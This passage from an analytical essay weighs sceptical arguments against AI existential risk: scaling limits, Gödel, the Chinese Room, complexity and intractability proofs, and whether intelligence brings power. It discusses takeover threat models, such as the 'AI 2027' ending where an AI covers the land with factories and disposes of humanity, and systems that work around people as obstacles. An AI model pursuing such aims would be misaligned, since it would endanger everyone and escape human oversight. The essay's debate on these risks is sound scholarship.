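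Stuart Russell, who takes the risk seriously, blames the unpredictable failures on the systems' basic design. He told Live Science in 2025 (*Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*) that they are enormous circuits that capture a concept only approximately, "essentially as a glorified lookup table", which leaves gaps. His example is Go, where ordinary players can easily beat supposedly superhuman programs. More training fills some of the gaps, but people find the others only when a model fails.

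Together these weaknesses make a better argument than a list of silly mistakes. To outmanoeuvre humanity, a machine would have to follow a plan for months while the world changed, which would require a sound model of the world, the ability to learn along the way, and very few errors. Even small error rates compound. A system that gets each step right 97% of the time, and never notices its own mistakes, will complete a chain of 20 steps correctly about 54% of the time and a chain of 100 steps about 5% of the time.

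If the weaknesses come from the method, more data and computing power will improve the systems without removing those weaknesses. Marcus wrote in 2012 that "a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon". Melanie Mitchell has likewise warned against treating success at narrow tasks as a first step towards general intelligence.

### What AI researchers thought in early 2025

The objection has considerable expert support. AAAI surveyed AI researchers and students for its March 2025 report, and 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Of the 475 respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research. About a fifth were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on, and only 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI. The 76% may therefore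 be a share of fewer than 475 people, perhaps those with the firmest opinions about AGI.

The question was also about whether scaling would produce AGI, not when AGI would arrive. A researcher could think scaling very unlikely to work and still expect somebody to find a better method within five years. Russell, who helped organise the report, thinks companies have bet on the wrong approach, yet he has warned about superintelligence for years. The chapter on embodied AI, perhaps the field with the most obvious failures, found "no intrinsic obstacles" to agents that match or surpass people. So the survey is good evidence that in early 2025 most respondents did not expect existing methods to be enough, but much weaker evidence that AGI is far away. Companies were already changing those methods, and Brookings noted that summer that they had turned to giving models more computing time for each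 question.

### The premises both sides leave out

Brookings used the limits of current systems to argue that there was "still plenty of time" to make superintelligence safe. That conclusion needs a premise that sceptics rarely state:

1. Today's systems lack abilities that a dangerous AI would need.
2. Nobody will supply those abilities for a long time, whether by scaling or by any other means.
3. So dangerous AI is a long way off.

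Sceptics have defended premise 1 in great detail, but without premise 2, the limits of today's systems show nothing about future ones. Marcus once began his case against Bostrom's story of a machine that turns everything into paperclips by observing that it is "certainly not realistic right now". Nobody in the debate had claimed that it was.

LeCun and Russell offer a reason why scaling should fail, which supports half of premise 2. The other half is harder for them to defend, because the critics who know best what is missing often have a plan for supplying it. LeCun wants machines to learn from the world directly. Marcus expects a return to symbolic reasoning, in which programs manipulate explicit rules and facts. If either is right about what is needed, somebody may build it. In 2024, LeCun predicted that general intelligence would take "years, maybe decades", a range that includes the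 forecasts of many people he disagrees with. In May 2026 he still expected slow change, but on different grounds. He told Axios that new technologies have historically needed 15 years to deliver their promised productivity gains (*AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026). That argument is about how fast businesses adopt a technology, and machines could become far more capable in the meantime.

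The computer scientist Cal Newport comes closer to asserting premise 2 outright. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, written after Coxon's resignation, he says that superintelligence, if it is possible at all, is "many, many key technical innovations away". To turn that into a forecast, he would also need to estimate how quickly those innovations will arrive. The companies answer that AI will help to find them, which Newport dismisses as an old trope of Silicon Valley futurists.

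Forecasts that extrapolate from past progress assume that enlarging models will keep improving them. *Will scaling work*, a dialogue between an invented Believer and Skeptic, calls it reasonable to expect powerful AI by 2040 or much sooner if companies can keep enlarging their models "and get better and more general performance as a result". The risk argument requires this improvement to reach every essential ability and continue past the human level, so a rising average is not enough if one of those abilities does not improve.

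The blogger Scott Alexander defends something close to this premise in an open letter to Steven Pinker. He admits that progress will level off eventually, but says there is "no compelling argument for placing the asymptote at any particular point", such as just below human ability. He is right, but he has no compelling argument for placing it above human ability either. Both sides should be unsure of the date because neither knows where progress will level off.

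Alexander's positive evidence is better. He cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto finding that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' benchmark scores, on subjects from grammar to software engineering. If abilities rise together, today's weak points should improve along with everything else. But the factor leaves about a fifth of the variation unexplained, and it reflects only what the benchmarks measure, which may not include learning a job over several months. Alexander accepts that AI is "spiky", better than people at some things and worse at others. He replies that continued improvement will eventually lift even its worst abilities above ours, but this follows only if those abilities are improving too.

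In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), Marcus discusses a paper with 442 authors that measured how performance changed with model size on a great many tasks. Larger models did better on some tasks but not on others, and Marcus says he had those other tasks in mind when he said that deep learning was hitting a wall. This is a much better claim than "language models are stupid", because later models could prove it wrong.

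### How the predictions turned out

In June 2022 a group of scholars argued by email about whether larger versions of GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, would eventually do all the intellectual work that people do. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2022) recalls that Pinker, Marcus, Ernest Davis and Douglas Hofstadter were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

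Marcus noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not reliably say how many trophies are on a table if you put two there and then add another. Alexander predicted that GPT-4, GPT-5 and their successors would overcome such failures, and by his account Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could add two and one, and GPT-5 could solve harder problems. Pinker's new example in 2023 was that the systems of the day couldn't work out that somebody alive in the morning and the evening must have been alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would "improve exponentially". Alexander is angry with Pinker and accuses him of dishonourable writing, but anyone can check that Alexander's prediction about arithmetic was right.

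The deeper objection could still hold even if its examples no longer do. Marcus used the trophies to illustrate a lack of understanding, and a model might learn to answer the question without gaining any. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses a distinction from cognitive science between competence, the underlying ability, and performance on a particular occasion. A child may fail a test because she misunderstands the wording, and a language model may fail because it cannot answer in the required format. A single success or failure therefore doesn't prove whether the ability is there, and GPT-3's blunders were weaker evidence than the sceptics thought. But a sceptic who explains away every later success as mere performance has stopped making predictions, which Pinker and Marcus had seemed to be doing.

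Marcus's research advice has also held up poorly. In Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), he said the field should stop focusing only on models like GPT-3 because they were not the right route to general intelligence. Most of the progress of the next five years came from people who kept working on them, though they may still be the wrong route. The 2025 claims of stagnation lasted an even shorter time. Live Science reported that some researchers in the AAAI survey took GPT-5's absence as a sign that progress had stalled, and Brookings wrote that training larger models had "hit a wall". By late 2026, OpenAI was selling GPT-6.

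Believers in rapid progress have made mistakes of their own, mostly by expecting advances too early. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, but no such intelligence existed by the end of 2023. Marcus pointed out in a later presentation that enthusiasts for driverless cars had to scale back their promises in 2022, when the developer Argo closed down. The cars did eventually arrive, and Newport, writing in September 2026, counts those that drive themselves through crowded cities among the most impressive AI systems in existence.

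A recent forecast missed by much less. *Humanity's Last Exam*, the paper that introduced a doctorate-level test of the same name, called it plausible that AI would score above 50% on the test by the end of 2025. The best model had scored 8.3% when the test appeared. By February 2026 the record was 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*.

These cases are hardly a fair sample, because people remember them for the point each one makes. In them, enthusiasts tended to be right about the direction but too early about the date, while sceptics did badly when they named something the next few models would be unable to do. Aaronson has himself been too sceptical. *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022) reproduces his admission that he "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution". He had once thought it might take centuries or millennia of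 research to know what to do with enough computing power. Aaronson is the same kind of expert as Newport, and he badly overestimated how many innovations remained, which is a reason for caution about Newport's "many, many".

### What the systems of late 2026 can do

AI systems now help to settle mathematical questions that had defeated people for generations. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. Formal verification means that a computer has checked every step of the reasoning, so a plausible but wrong argument could not have passed. The paper also mentions a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. Alexander goes further on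 Navier–Stokes and credits an internal OpenAI model with solving it.

These results refute the claims that such systems can only repeat or rearrange what people have written and that they cannot sustain a long chain of exact reasoning. They are weaker evidence against Brookings's 2025 observation that the gains from the new reasoning methods had so far been limited to science, mathematics, logic and coding, where the right answers are clear, since mathematics is the clearest example of such a field. The checking may also lend some support to Marcus's view, because the programs that do it are symbolic systems of the sort he recommends.

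The same models still get wrong some questions that most people find simple. Kelly and colleagues at Google assembled 544 such questions. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those at the front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model answered them repeatedly, so the researchers could measure both a ceiling (whether a model can get a family right at least once in several attempts) and a floor (whether it gets all the variants right consistently across attempts).

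On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Their ceiling was 100%, but their floor averaged 86%, with a range of about 80% to 92%. The worst model had a gap of 80 percentage points between ceiling and floor. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

The exam exaggerates the weakness in one respect. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, in May or June 2026, so the best models presumably do better on simple questions chosen at random. The exam also required only that a majority of people could do each task. Even so, the complaint about unpredictable failure still holds. The perfect ceiling suggests that the best models have the abilities the exam calls for,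 and the floor shows that they don't always use them. That supports a narrower criticism than the one Marcus made of GPT-3.

The evidence on world models is more mixed than either side suggests. *FlowBench* (2026) tested how well people and AI systems judge where objects are in a scene. On photographs of real scenes, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat the pooled human score in every category, even at a low effort setting. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

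| Type of question | People | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations, such as which object is closer | 87.2 | 89.5 | 94.2 |
| Distances, such as how many objects are within a given range | 71.3 | 80.6 | 85.6 |

People and models answered different subsets of the questions, and two participants found it unnatural to judge centimetres from a single picture, so the exact margins mean little. In simulated scenes, people still beat every model that had not been specially trained for the benchmark. But LeCun and Browning's argument gave no reason to expect the results for real scenes, since the models had no three-dimensional input or built-in geometry. One reply is that current systems learn from images as well as text, so "language alone" no longer describes them. That is fair, but it means that LeCun and Browning could be right that a system trained on language alone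 until the heat death of the universe would fall short of human intelligence, and their claim would still have no bearing on the systems people worry about.

Judging a scene is easier than acting in it. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) catalogues AI systems' failures at physical tasks, including dropped objects, collisions, bad timing and loss of balance. Answering a question about a photograph or writing a proof doesn't test whether a machine can keep track of a changing situation for weeks. These tests also don't address the sceptics' complaint about continual learning, because a model can pass them all without remembering any of them afterwards.

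Current systems have real limits, but fewer than in 2022, and those that remain mostly concern reliability and learning over time. Anyone who cites these limits as evidence of safety has to show that they will last. If sceptics are right about the limits of current methods but engineers find another method, the danger is delayed, and the delay helps only if people use it to make AI safer.

### Dangerous without being an existential threat

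Marcus, by contrast, sees unreliability as a danger, and has never argued that weak AI is safe. In a 2023 talk, *The urgent risks of runaway AI*, he warned about how fast companies were putting untrustworthy technology into people's lives. A system that gets facts wrong does little harm in a laboratory, but a great deal once millions of people rely on it or somebody uses it to produce convincing falsehoods cheaply.

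In Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, Marcus described how bad the misuse of AI could get. Somebody uses AI to throw the markets into chaos, Americans wrongly blame Russia, and the dispute escalates, perhaps to nuclear war. This scenario doesn't require an AI that has its own goals or is smarter than people. "Extinction? I don't know," he added. In September 2026, according to Talking Points Memo, he thought Coxon exaggerated what AI was likely to do soon but found Coxon's account of the companies plausible and disconcerting. Later that month, he argued in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) that the companies could not be left to regulate themselves. Newport similarly expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" and wants governments to intervene.

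This is a coherent view, and it answers the charge that anyone who doubts superintelligence must be complacent. But it assumes that dangerous uses of AI need more reliability than current systems have, and whether they do depends on the task. A surgeon's assistant has to be right every time, but someone trying to break into a computer network can fail a hundred times and succeed once, so for that purpose the best performance in Kelly and colleagues' exam matters more than the worst. Unreliability protects us best against long plans that a single uncorrected mistake would ruin. Marcus expects superintelligence eventually, so he can't rely on that protection for ever, and his doubts about extinction have to rest on other steps of the risk argument.

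## The case that a superior mind cannot be built

Doubts about today's systems no longer apply once engineers find a better method. Some philosophers, mathematicians and cognitive scientists have tried to argue that no method could ever succeed. If one of them is right, step 1 of the risk argument fails for good. But a proof that no machine can have a mind like ours would not necessarily show that no machine can outwit us.

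### Can a machine do anything new?

The oldest of these arguments comes from Ada Lovelace, who in the 1840s described the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. Turing (1950) quotes her remark that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. The argument is that a machine does only what its instructions determine, and people write the instructions, so everything in the output came from people. People often add that a creation cannot surpass its maker, since makers can't put in what they don't have.

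The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true, because people can write instructions for finding an answer they don't know. AlphaZero's designers didn't know the moves it would win with at Go, so they couldn't have given it those moves. Turing traced the objection to the false assumption that anyone who has a fact in mind sees all its consequences at once. He wrote that machines took him by surprise "with great frequency", largely because he had not carefully worked out what they would do.

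He expected critics to answer that the surprise was due to some creative act of his own and reflected no credit on the machine. That may be true, but who deserves the credit doesn't affect how dangerous a machine is. A chess program can beat the people who wrote it even if they deserve all the praise for its moves.

Lovelace also denied, in a passage that Yampolskiy reprints, that the engine could anticipate "analytical relations or truths". AI systems have since helped to prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians, so her denial is wrong as a claim about machines in general. Turing, following the physicist Douglas Hartree, more charitably took her to mean that the evidence she had gave her no reason to expect more. He thought that most claims that a machine will never do something, such as fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream, arise in a similar way. In his view, people see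 thousands of machines in a lifetime, each of them ugly and useful for only one narrow purpose, and conclude that all machines must be like that.

### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

Experience of past machines can't show what is impossible for future ones. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, points out that computability is a logical or mathematical notion, so a sceptic who believes that some part of human thinking lies beyond every computer needs a proof. The philosopher J. R. Lucas thought he had one. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel had published thirty years earlier. The argument goes like this:

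1. Suppose somebody presents a machine as a complete model of a human mind. The machine applies definite rules to definite starting assumptions, so the truths of arithmetic it can produce are the theorems of some formal system, S.
2. Suppose S is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite, and that it is strong enough for simple arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence, G, that amounts to "S cannot prove this sentence".
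3. If S proved G, it would contradict itself. So S cannot prove G, which is exactly what G states, and G is therefore true.
4. A person can follow this reasoning and see that G is true. The machine cannot produce G.
5. So a person can do something that the machine can't, and the machine is not a complete model of a mind.

Adding G to the machine's assumptions doesn't help, because the enlarged machine has a new unprovable sentence. Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent proposes any machine and he then finds a sentence it cannot prove.

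The problem is in step 4. By following Gödel's proof, a person can see only that *if* S is consistent, G is true, and a machine working within S can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the person must also know that S is consistent. But Gödel's second theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. So if our minds work by some system S, we can't prove that S is consistent either. In conversation with Lucas, the philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested another objection, that people may be inconsistent machines, to which the theorem doesn't apply.

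Lucas granted that people contradict themselves, but replied that they treat contradictions as mistakes and withdraw them, whereas an inconsistent system can prove anything. He also argued that we have to assume our own consistency in order to think. That may be true, but having to assume we are consistent doesn't make us consistent. Lucas himself mentioned the best reason for caution, which is that the informal theory of sets, deeply embedded in common-sense thinking, turned out to contain a contradiction.

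The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* collects several further objections. Paul Benacerraf pointed out that you have to understand a system thoroughly to write down G for it, and a system that captured a human mind might be too complicated for any human to understand. C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but nobody concludes that Lucas has a lesser kind of mind.

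The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books, and in the second he tried to repair it with the following reasoning. Suppose a formal system F captures all my mathematical reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound (that it yields only truths), so F is sound, and so is the system F′ that I get by adding to F the assumption that I am F. I can then see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove that sentence, even though F′ includes everything I can work out if I am F. Penrose concludes from this contradiction that no such F exists.

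This version assumes that I know my own reasoning to be sound, which is a stronger premise than Lucas's. The philosopher David Chalmers considered this premise the weakest point, and mathematicians' past errors give reason to doubt it. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the error only 11 years later. Penrose replied that such slips are correctable and that only "unassailable" truths count. The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that Penrose never made clear what "unassailable" means. Gödel himself concluded more cautiously from his work that either the human mind surpasses any finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable, and he did not claim to have proved which.

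Even if Lucas's argument were sound, it would do little to reassure anyone about AI. He accepted that a machine might do better "in nearly all respects than a human mind can", and called the question that defeats it rather trivial. A machine could design a virus or empty a bank account without recognising its own Gödel sentence. Lucas also wrote that if engineers built something so complicated that it became unpredictable and began to do intelligent things nobody had programmed, this would not refute him, because it would no longer be a machine in his sense. In his view, we would then have found a second way of making minds, by constructing "very, very complicated systems of, say, valves and relays". His thesis therefore restricts what we may call a machine, and leaves open whether people can build a mind that exceeds their own.

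Penrose drew the bolder conclusion that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells, and that understanding it may require a revolution in physics. The vision scientist Stanley Klein doubted that delicate quantum effects could influence neurons in anything as warm and floppy as a brain. Even if Penrose is right and ordinary computers can't do what brains do, brains are physical objects, and engineers who understood the new physics might build devices that used it.

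### Searle's Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the characters the rulebook gives in response, and passes them back. The answers are so good that the people outside believe they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but the man understands neither the questions nor the answers.

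Searle's Chinese room argument compares a computer to a man who uses a rulebook to answer questions in Chinese without understanding the language. Searle argued that a computer handles symbols by their shape, whereas thoughts have meaning, and that handling shapes can't produce meaning. He concluded that running a program is never enough to produce a mind. One common reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole room, including the rulebook, might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not understand any Chinese. Philosophers have disagreed about the argument for more than forty years.

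Turing had already answered a simpler argument of this kind. In 1949 the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson declared that no machine could equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it had felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that we never observe other people's feelings directly either, so if we demand that sort of proof from a machine, we should also doubt that other people have feelings. He added that consciousness was mysterious, but that we didn't have to solve the mystery to find out what machines could do.

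The risk argument does not depend on settling this dispute. Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) argues against "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. Searle had no objection there to "weak AI", which treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind. If the messages coming out of the room are orders to a bank, the money moves whether or not the man knows what he has written. If the rulebook is good enough to win negotiations in Chinese, the people outside will lose them even if nobody in the room understands the conversation.

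Searle nevertheless wrote in his 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that the prospect of superintelligent computers killing us all by themselves "is not a real danger", because they have, literally speaking, "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" (quoted in Hibbard, 2014, *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*). According to The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Searle told readers they need not fear computers "intentionally setting out on their own to destroy us".

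Searle's use of "intentionally" assumes that only a being with real intentions can do this kind of damage, and the Chinese Room doesn't support that assumption. On his view, a chess program has no real intention to win, but it still blocks your escape and takes your queen. Someone who accepts everything Searle says about meaning can restate the risk argument without mental vocabulary, as a worry about systems whose outputs reliably push the world towards certain results and work around obstacles, including people. Whether anyone will build a system that pushes towards harmful results is a separate question, and the answer doesn't depend on what the system feels.

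If Searle is right, one part of the danger looks worse. Some people would accept human extinction if conscious, wiser machines replaced us. But on his account computer programs could never be conscious, so nobody would be left to experience anything.

### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith draw on the study of complex systems, such as the weather, in which countless parts affect one another and small differences grow into large ones. The case in Landgrebe and Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) runs roughly as follows:

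1. The human mind is, or depends on, a complex system.
2. No mathematical model can reproduce the behaviour of such a system adequately.
3. A computer can only run mathematical models.
4. So no computer can reproduce the human mind, and none will match its intelligence.

They argue that training on data doesn't solve this problem, because a complex system keeps changing and records of its past behavior don't represent what it will do next.

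Premise 2 has real support. Nobody can forecast the weather on a given afternoon, or a conversation, three months ahead. But predicting a particular system is different from producing another of the same kind. A weather model that gets the date of every storm wrong can still generate storms that behave like real ones. Likewise, a simulated brain might soon diverge from the original and still be just as clever. Turing considered a related objection, that a digital machine can't mimic a nervous system in which a slight change in one impulse may have large effects. He accepted that the two must differ but thought that somebody questioning them could not use the difference to tell them apart.

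The second half of step 4 is much weaker. Matching or exceeding an ability doesn't require copying the thing that has it. Aeroplanes outfly birds without flapping, and the best Go programs don't simulate a Go player's brain. People often outwit one another without modelling anyone's neurons.

Landgrebe and Smith could reply that ruling the world is not like Go, since markets, armies and crowds are complex systems too, and a computer can't control them without being able to model them. That is a serious reason to doubt stories in which a machine foresees everything. But generals and traders can't model those systems either, and they get by on rough guesses. To defeat us, a machine would need only better guesses than ours, not an exact model. To rule this out, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that people cope with complexity in some way that no computation could approximate.

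### A proof that learning humanlike behaviour is intractable

In the most recent argument, Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and five colleagues accept that thinking may be a form of computation. They argue that humanlike AI is possible in principle but that nobody could ever find it in practice. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect as many error-free examples as they like of situations paired with things people do in them, and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. A program that responds to situations in humanlike ways exists, and Ingenia only has to find it.

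The standard of success is very low. Let *B* be the set of possible behaviours and *B*ₛ the set of humanlike ones in situation *s*. The program *A* has to satisfy

P(*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ) ≥ |*B*ₛ| ÷ |*B*| + ε(*n*)

where *n* is the length of the description of a situation and ε(*n*) is a small margin, which may shrink as situations get longer but not too fast. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours were humanlike, random choice would succeed 1% of the time, and Ingenia's program would need to do slightly better than 1%. Ingenia doesn't even have to succeed every time, only with some reasonable probability.

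Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the task is still intractable. It may be feasible for very simple situations, but as situations grow more complex, the time and data that any method needs soon become astronomical. Their proof uses a known result about an artificial puzzle. You receive strings of 0s and 1s, each labeled 0 or 1, and a promise that either some short, fast program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. You have to find out which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, you could run it on the strings and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beat chance, the first case would hold, and otherwise the second. That would solve an intractable puzzle quickly, so Ingenia can't have such a method.

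Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto describes a gap in the proof in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). Ingenia's method only had to work on human behaviour, but the proof gives it labels from any source that a computer can sample quickly, and most such sources have nothing to do with people. The proof therefore doesn't show that learning from human behaviour is impossible. The theorem does hold if "AI-by-Learning" means learning from *any* such source, but then it concerns learning in general, and computer scientists have known for decades that some patterns are unlearnable.

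A small example shows why the difference matters. You are choosing which of 50 guests to invite, subject to a list of conditions. There are more than a quadrillion possible guest lists, and when conditions can involve three guests at a time ("Ann, Ben or Cara must come"), computer scientists know of no method that is fast for every list of conditions. Now suppose that each condition involves only two guests:

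- Ann or Ben must come.
- Ben and Cara can't both come.
- If Ann comes, Cara comes.

When each condition on the guest list involves only two guests, each choice forces others. If Ann is left out, Ben has to come, so Cara can't, and the list is finished. A computer can follow such a chain quickly however many guests there are. Even with three guests per condition, programs solve many large problems of this sort, because the ones that arise in practice tend to have some structure to exploit. "Hard in the worst case" means that every fast method fails on some instances, but a given instance may not be one of them.

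Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, for example, and their sentences mostly obey a grammar. Guerzhoy shows that ignoring this structure leads to false conclusions. If "human behaviour" in the proof is replaced with "the correct labels for ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs, the same reasoning implies that no machine can learn to label them, but machines learned to do so in 2012. The reasoning would also rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

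People can carry out almost any procedure with pen and paper, including encryption, whose results look random to anyone without the key. A defender might try to repair the proof by arguing that this makes some human behaviour unlearnable. Guerzhoy answers that the learner's task may become easy if the data include the written working, and is no longer natural or interesting if they don't. People can't guess the output of a secret code from examples either, so a machine would not be inferior to us because it failed to.

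Van Rooij and colleagues also predict that AI systems that seem humanlike will fail under rigorous testing and be "wrong in exponentially many situations". The failures that Kelly and colleagues found on simple questions partly fit this prediction. But language models already predict the next word of human writing far better than chance, which is hard to reconcile with a theorem that sets so low a standard for success. Van Rooij and colleagues also say that if someone finds an AI very humanlike, the tests weren't critical enough, so it is hard to see what result could count against their prediction.

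Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that learning humanlike behaviour is feasible, and he agrees that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. Van Rooij and colleagues mainly argued against inevitability, and they may well be right about that, but the risk argument requires only that people *can* build such systems. It also doesn't require the systems to resemble us. AlphaZero didn't learn Go by imitating people, so it wasn't solving Ingenia's problem.

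### Chalmers's arguments that it is possible

A failed proof that something is impossible doesn't show that it is possible. The best-known positive case is *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), by the philosopher who also criticised Penrose. It gives two arguments for human-level AI. The first is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too. The second is that the brain is a machine, that we will eventually be able to emulate it (reproduce its workings in a computer), and that the emulation will be as intelligent as the original. Chalmers allows that a catastrophe or a decision not to proceed could prevent either outcome. He also uses "before too long" to mean within centuries, so these arguments support the "can" of step 1 but not its "perhaps soon".

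The argument from evolution depends on engineers being able to match what evolution did with billions of years and an immense number of organisms. Engineers can work towards a goal and copy what already exists, which should save a lot of time, but nobody knows how much. Evolution's success on Earth is also weaker evidence than it seems that intelligence is easy to produce, because any species that asks the question will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, however rarely that happens. Nor does the argument show that a computer can run what evolution produced. Penrose could accept that evolution built the brain and still hold that no program can imitate it.

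The argument from emulation assumes that a computer can reproduce everything about the brain that matters to intelligence, which Lucas, Penrose, and Landgrebe and Smith deny. It also assumes that people will learn to scan and simulate a brain in enough detail. Searle would deny that an emulation was conscious, but if it solved the same problems as the person it copied, it would still be intelligent in the sense that matters for risk.

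Neither argument alone shows that AI can exceed the human level. Chalmers needs the further premise that people or machines can improve on whatever method produced the first human-level AI. This is plausible for emulation, because a faster computer would speed up the copy without anyone having to understand intelligence. A copy that ran ten times faster than the original would do a year's thinking in about five weeks. The premise is also plausible more generally, because evolution worked under constraints that engineers can ignore, such as having to fit the brain through the birth canal and run it on the energy from food.

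### What a sound proof would rule out

Anyone who rejects all these replies can still ask how much safety each argument would buy.

| Argument | What it would rule out if sound | Dangerous AI it would leave possible |
|---|---|---|
| Lovelace | Machines that originate anything | Tools in the hands of malicious people |
| Lucas and Penrose | A computer that can do everything a mind can | One that beats us at nearly everything |
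| Searle | A program that understands or is conscious by virtue of running | One that acts as effectively without understanding |
| Landgrebe and Smith | A computer that reproduces the human mind | One that gets better results by other means |
| van Rooij and colleagues | A feasible way to learn humanlike behaviour from examples | One whose abilities are great but not humanlike |

Only Lovelace's argument would rule out superintelligence by itself, and experience has refuted it more clearly than the others. Landgrebe and Smith mean their argument to rule out superintelligence too, but it needs the extra claim that computers can't even approximate the way people cope with a complex world. The remaining arguments concern consciousness, completeness or resemblance to us, and a machine could lack all three and still be dangerous.

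To rule out dangerous AI, a sceptic would have to show that machines cannot become much better than people at planning, persuasion or designing weapons. Some limits surely exist, since computers need time, energy and materials, but nobody has shown where they lie, or where the levelling-off that Alexander expects would happen.

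## The case that more intelligence would not bring overwhelming power

A sceptic can accept that machines will one day be more intelligent than people and still deny step 2 of the risk argument, that such intelligence brings great power. Intelligence is useful, but it doesn't make concrete set faster or reveal what is on the sea floor. The same doubt applies to the intelligence explosion in step 1, since a machine that improves itself also needs chips, electricity and experimental results.

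### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

In autumn 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined, and explained his views in an open letter in September and then in a long essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). He was arguing against scenarios such as "AI 2027", which Alexander helped write. In one of its endings, an AI spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels before it gets rid of humanity.

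In the letter, as Alexander quotes it, Pinker complains that such scenarios treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" that rises from animals through dull and clever people to AI, and finally to a superintelligence that knows everything. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

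The point about experiments is stronger, because it would hold even if intelligence were a single quantity. A machine might design a drug in an afternoon, but showing that the drug is safe to take for five years would still require a five-year trial in people. However, much useful knowledge is already written down, and some experiments are very quick. Someone trying to break into a bank's computers can test a thousand variations of an attack in an evening and see at once which work.

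Dean Ball, a policy writer formerly at the Hoover Institution, makes a related complaint in a 2026 essay titled *2023*. He thinks people who worry about AI too readily assume that a superintelligence could do whatever their argument needs, simply because it is a superintelligence. That would make step 2 true by definition. To support it properly, they would have to name the abilities and explain how they would bring power.

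Alexander replies that his argument doesn't require omniscience. He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that later models will be more intelligent still and at some point will pass us. He adds that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists call *g* and that underlies IQ tests. Researchers have found similar patterns within rats, primates and birds, and across species, which fits the common-sense view that chimpanzees are cleverer than mice.

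Alexander also cites *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), a spoof proof, published on April Fools' Day, that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One of its seven arguments is that "human-level largeness" is meaningless because size could be height, weight, volume or "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height", so any machine will be larger than us on some measures and smaller on others. Another is that people can already be any size they like by standing on a chair or putting on a thick sweater. Alexander concludes that a word can be vague in close cases and still be clear in extreme ones. We may not know whether a short, fat man is bigger than a tall, thin one, but we know that a cruise ship is bigger than both.

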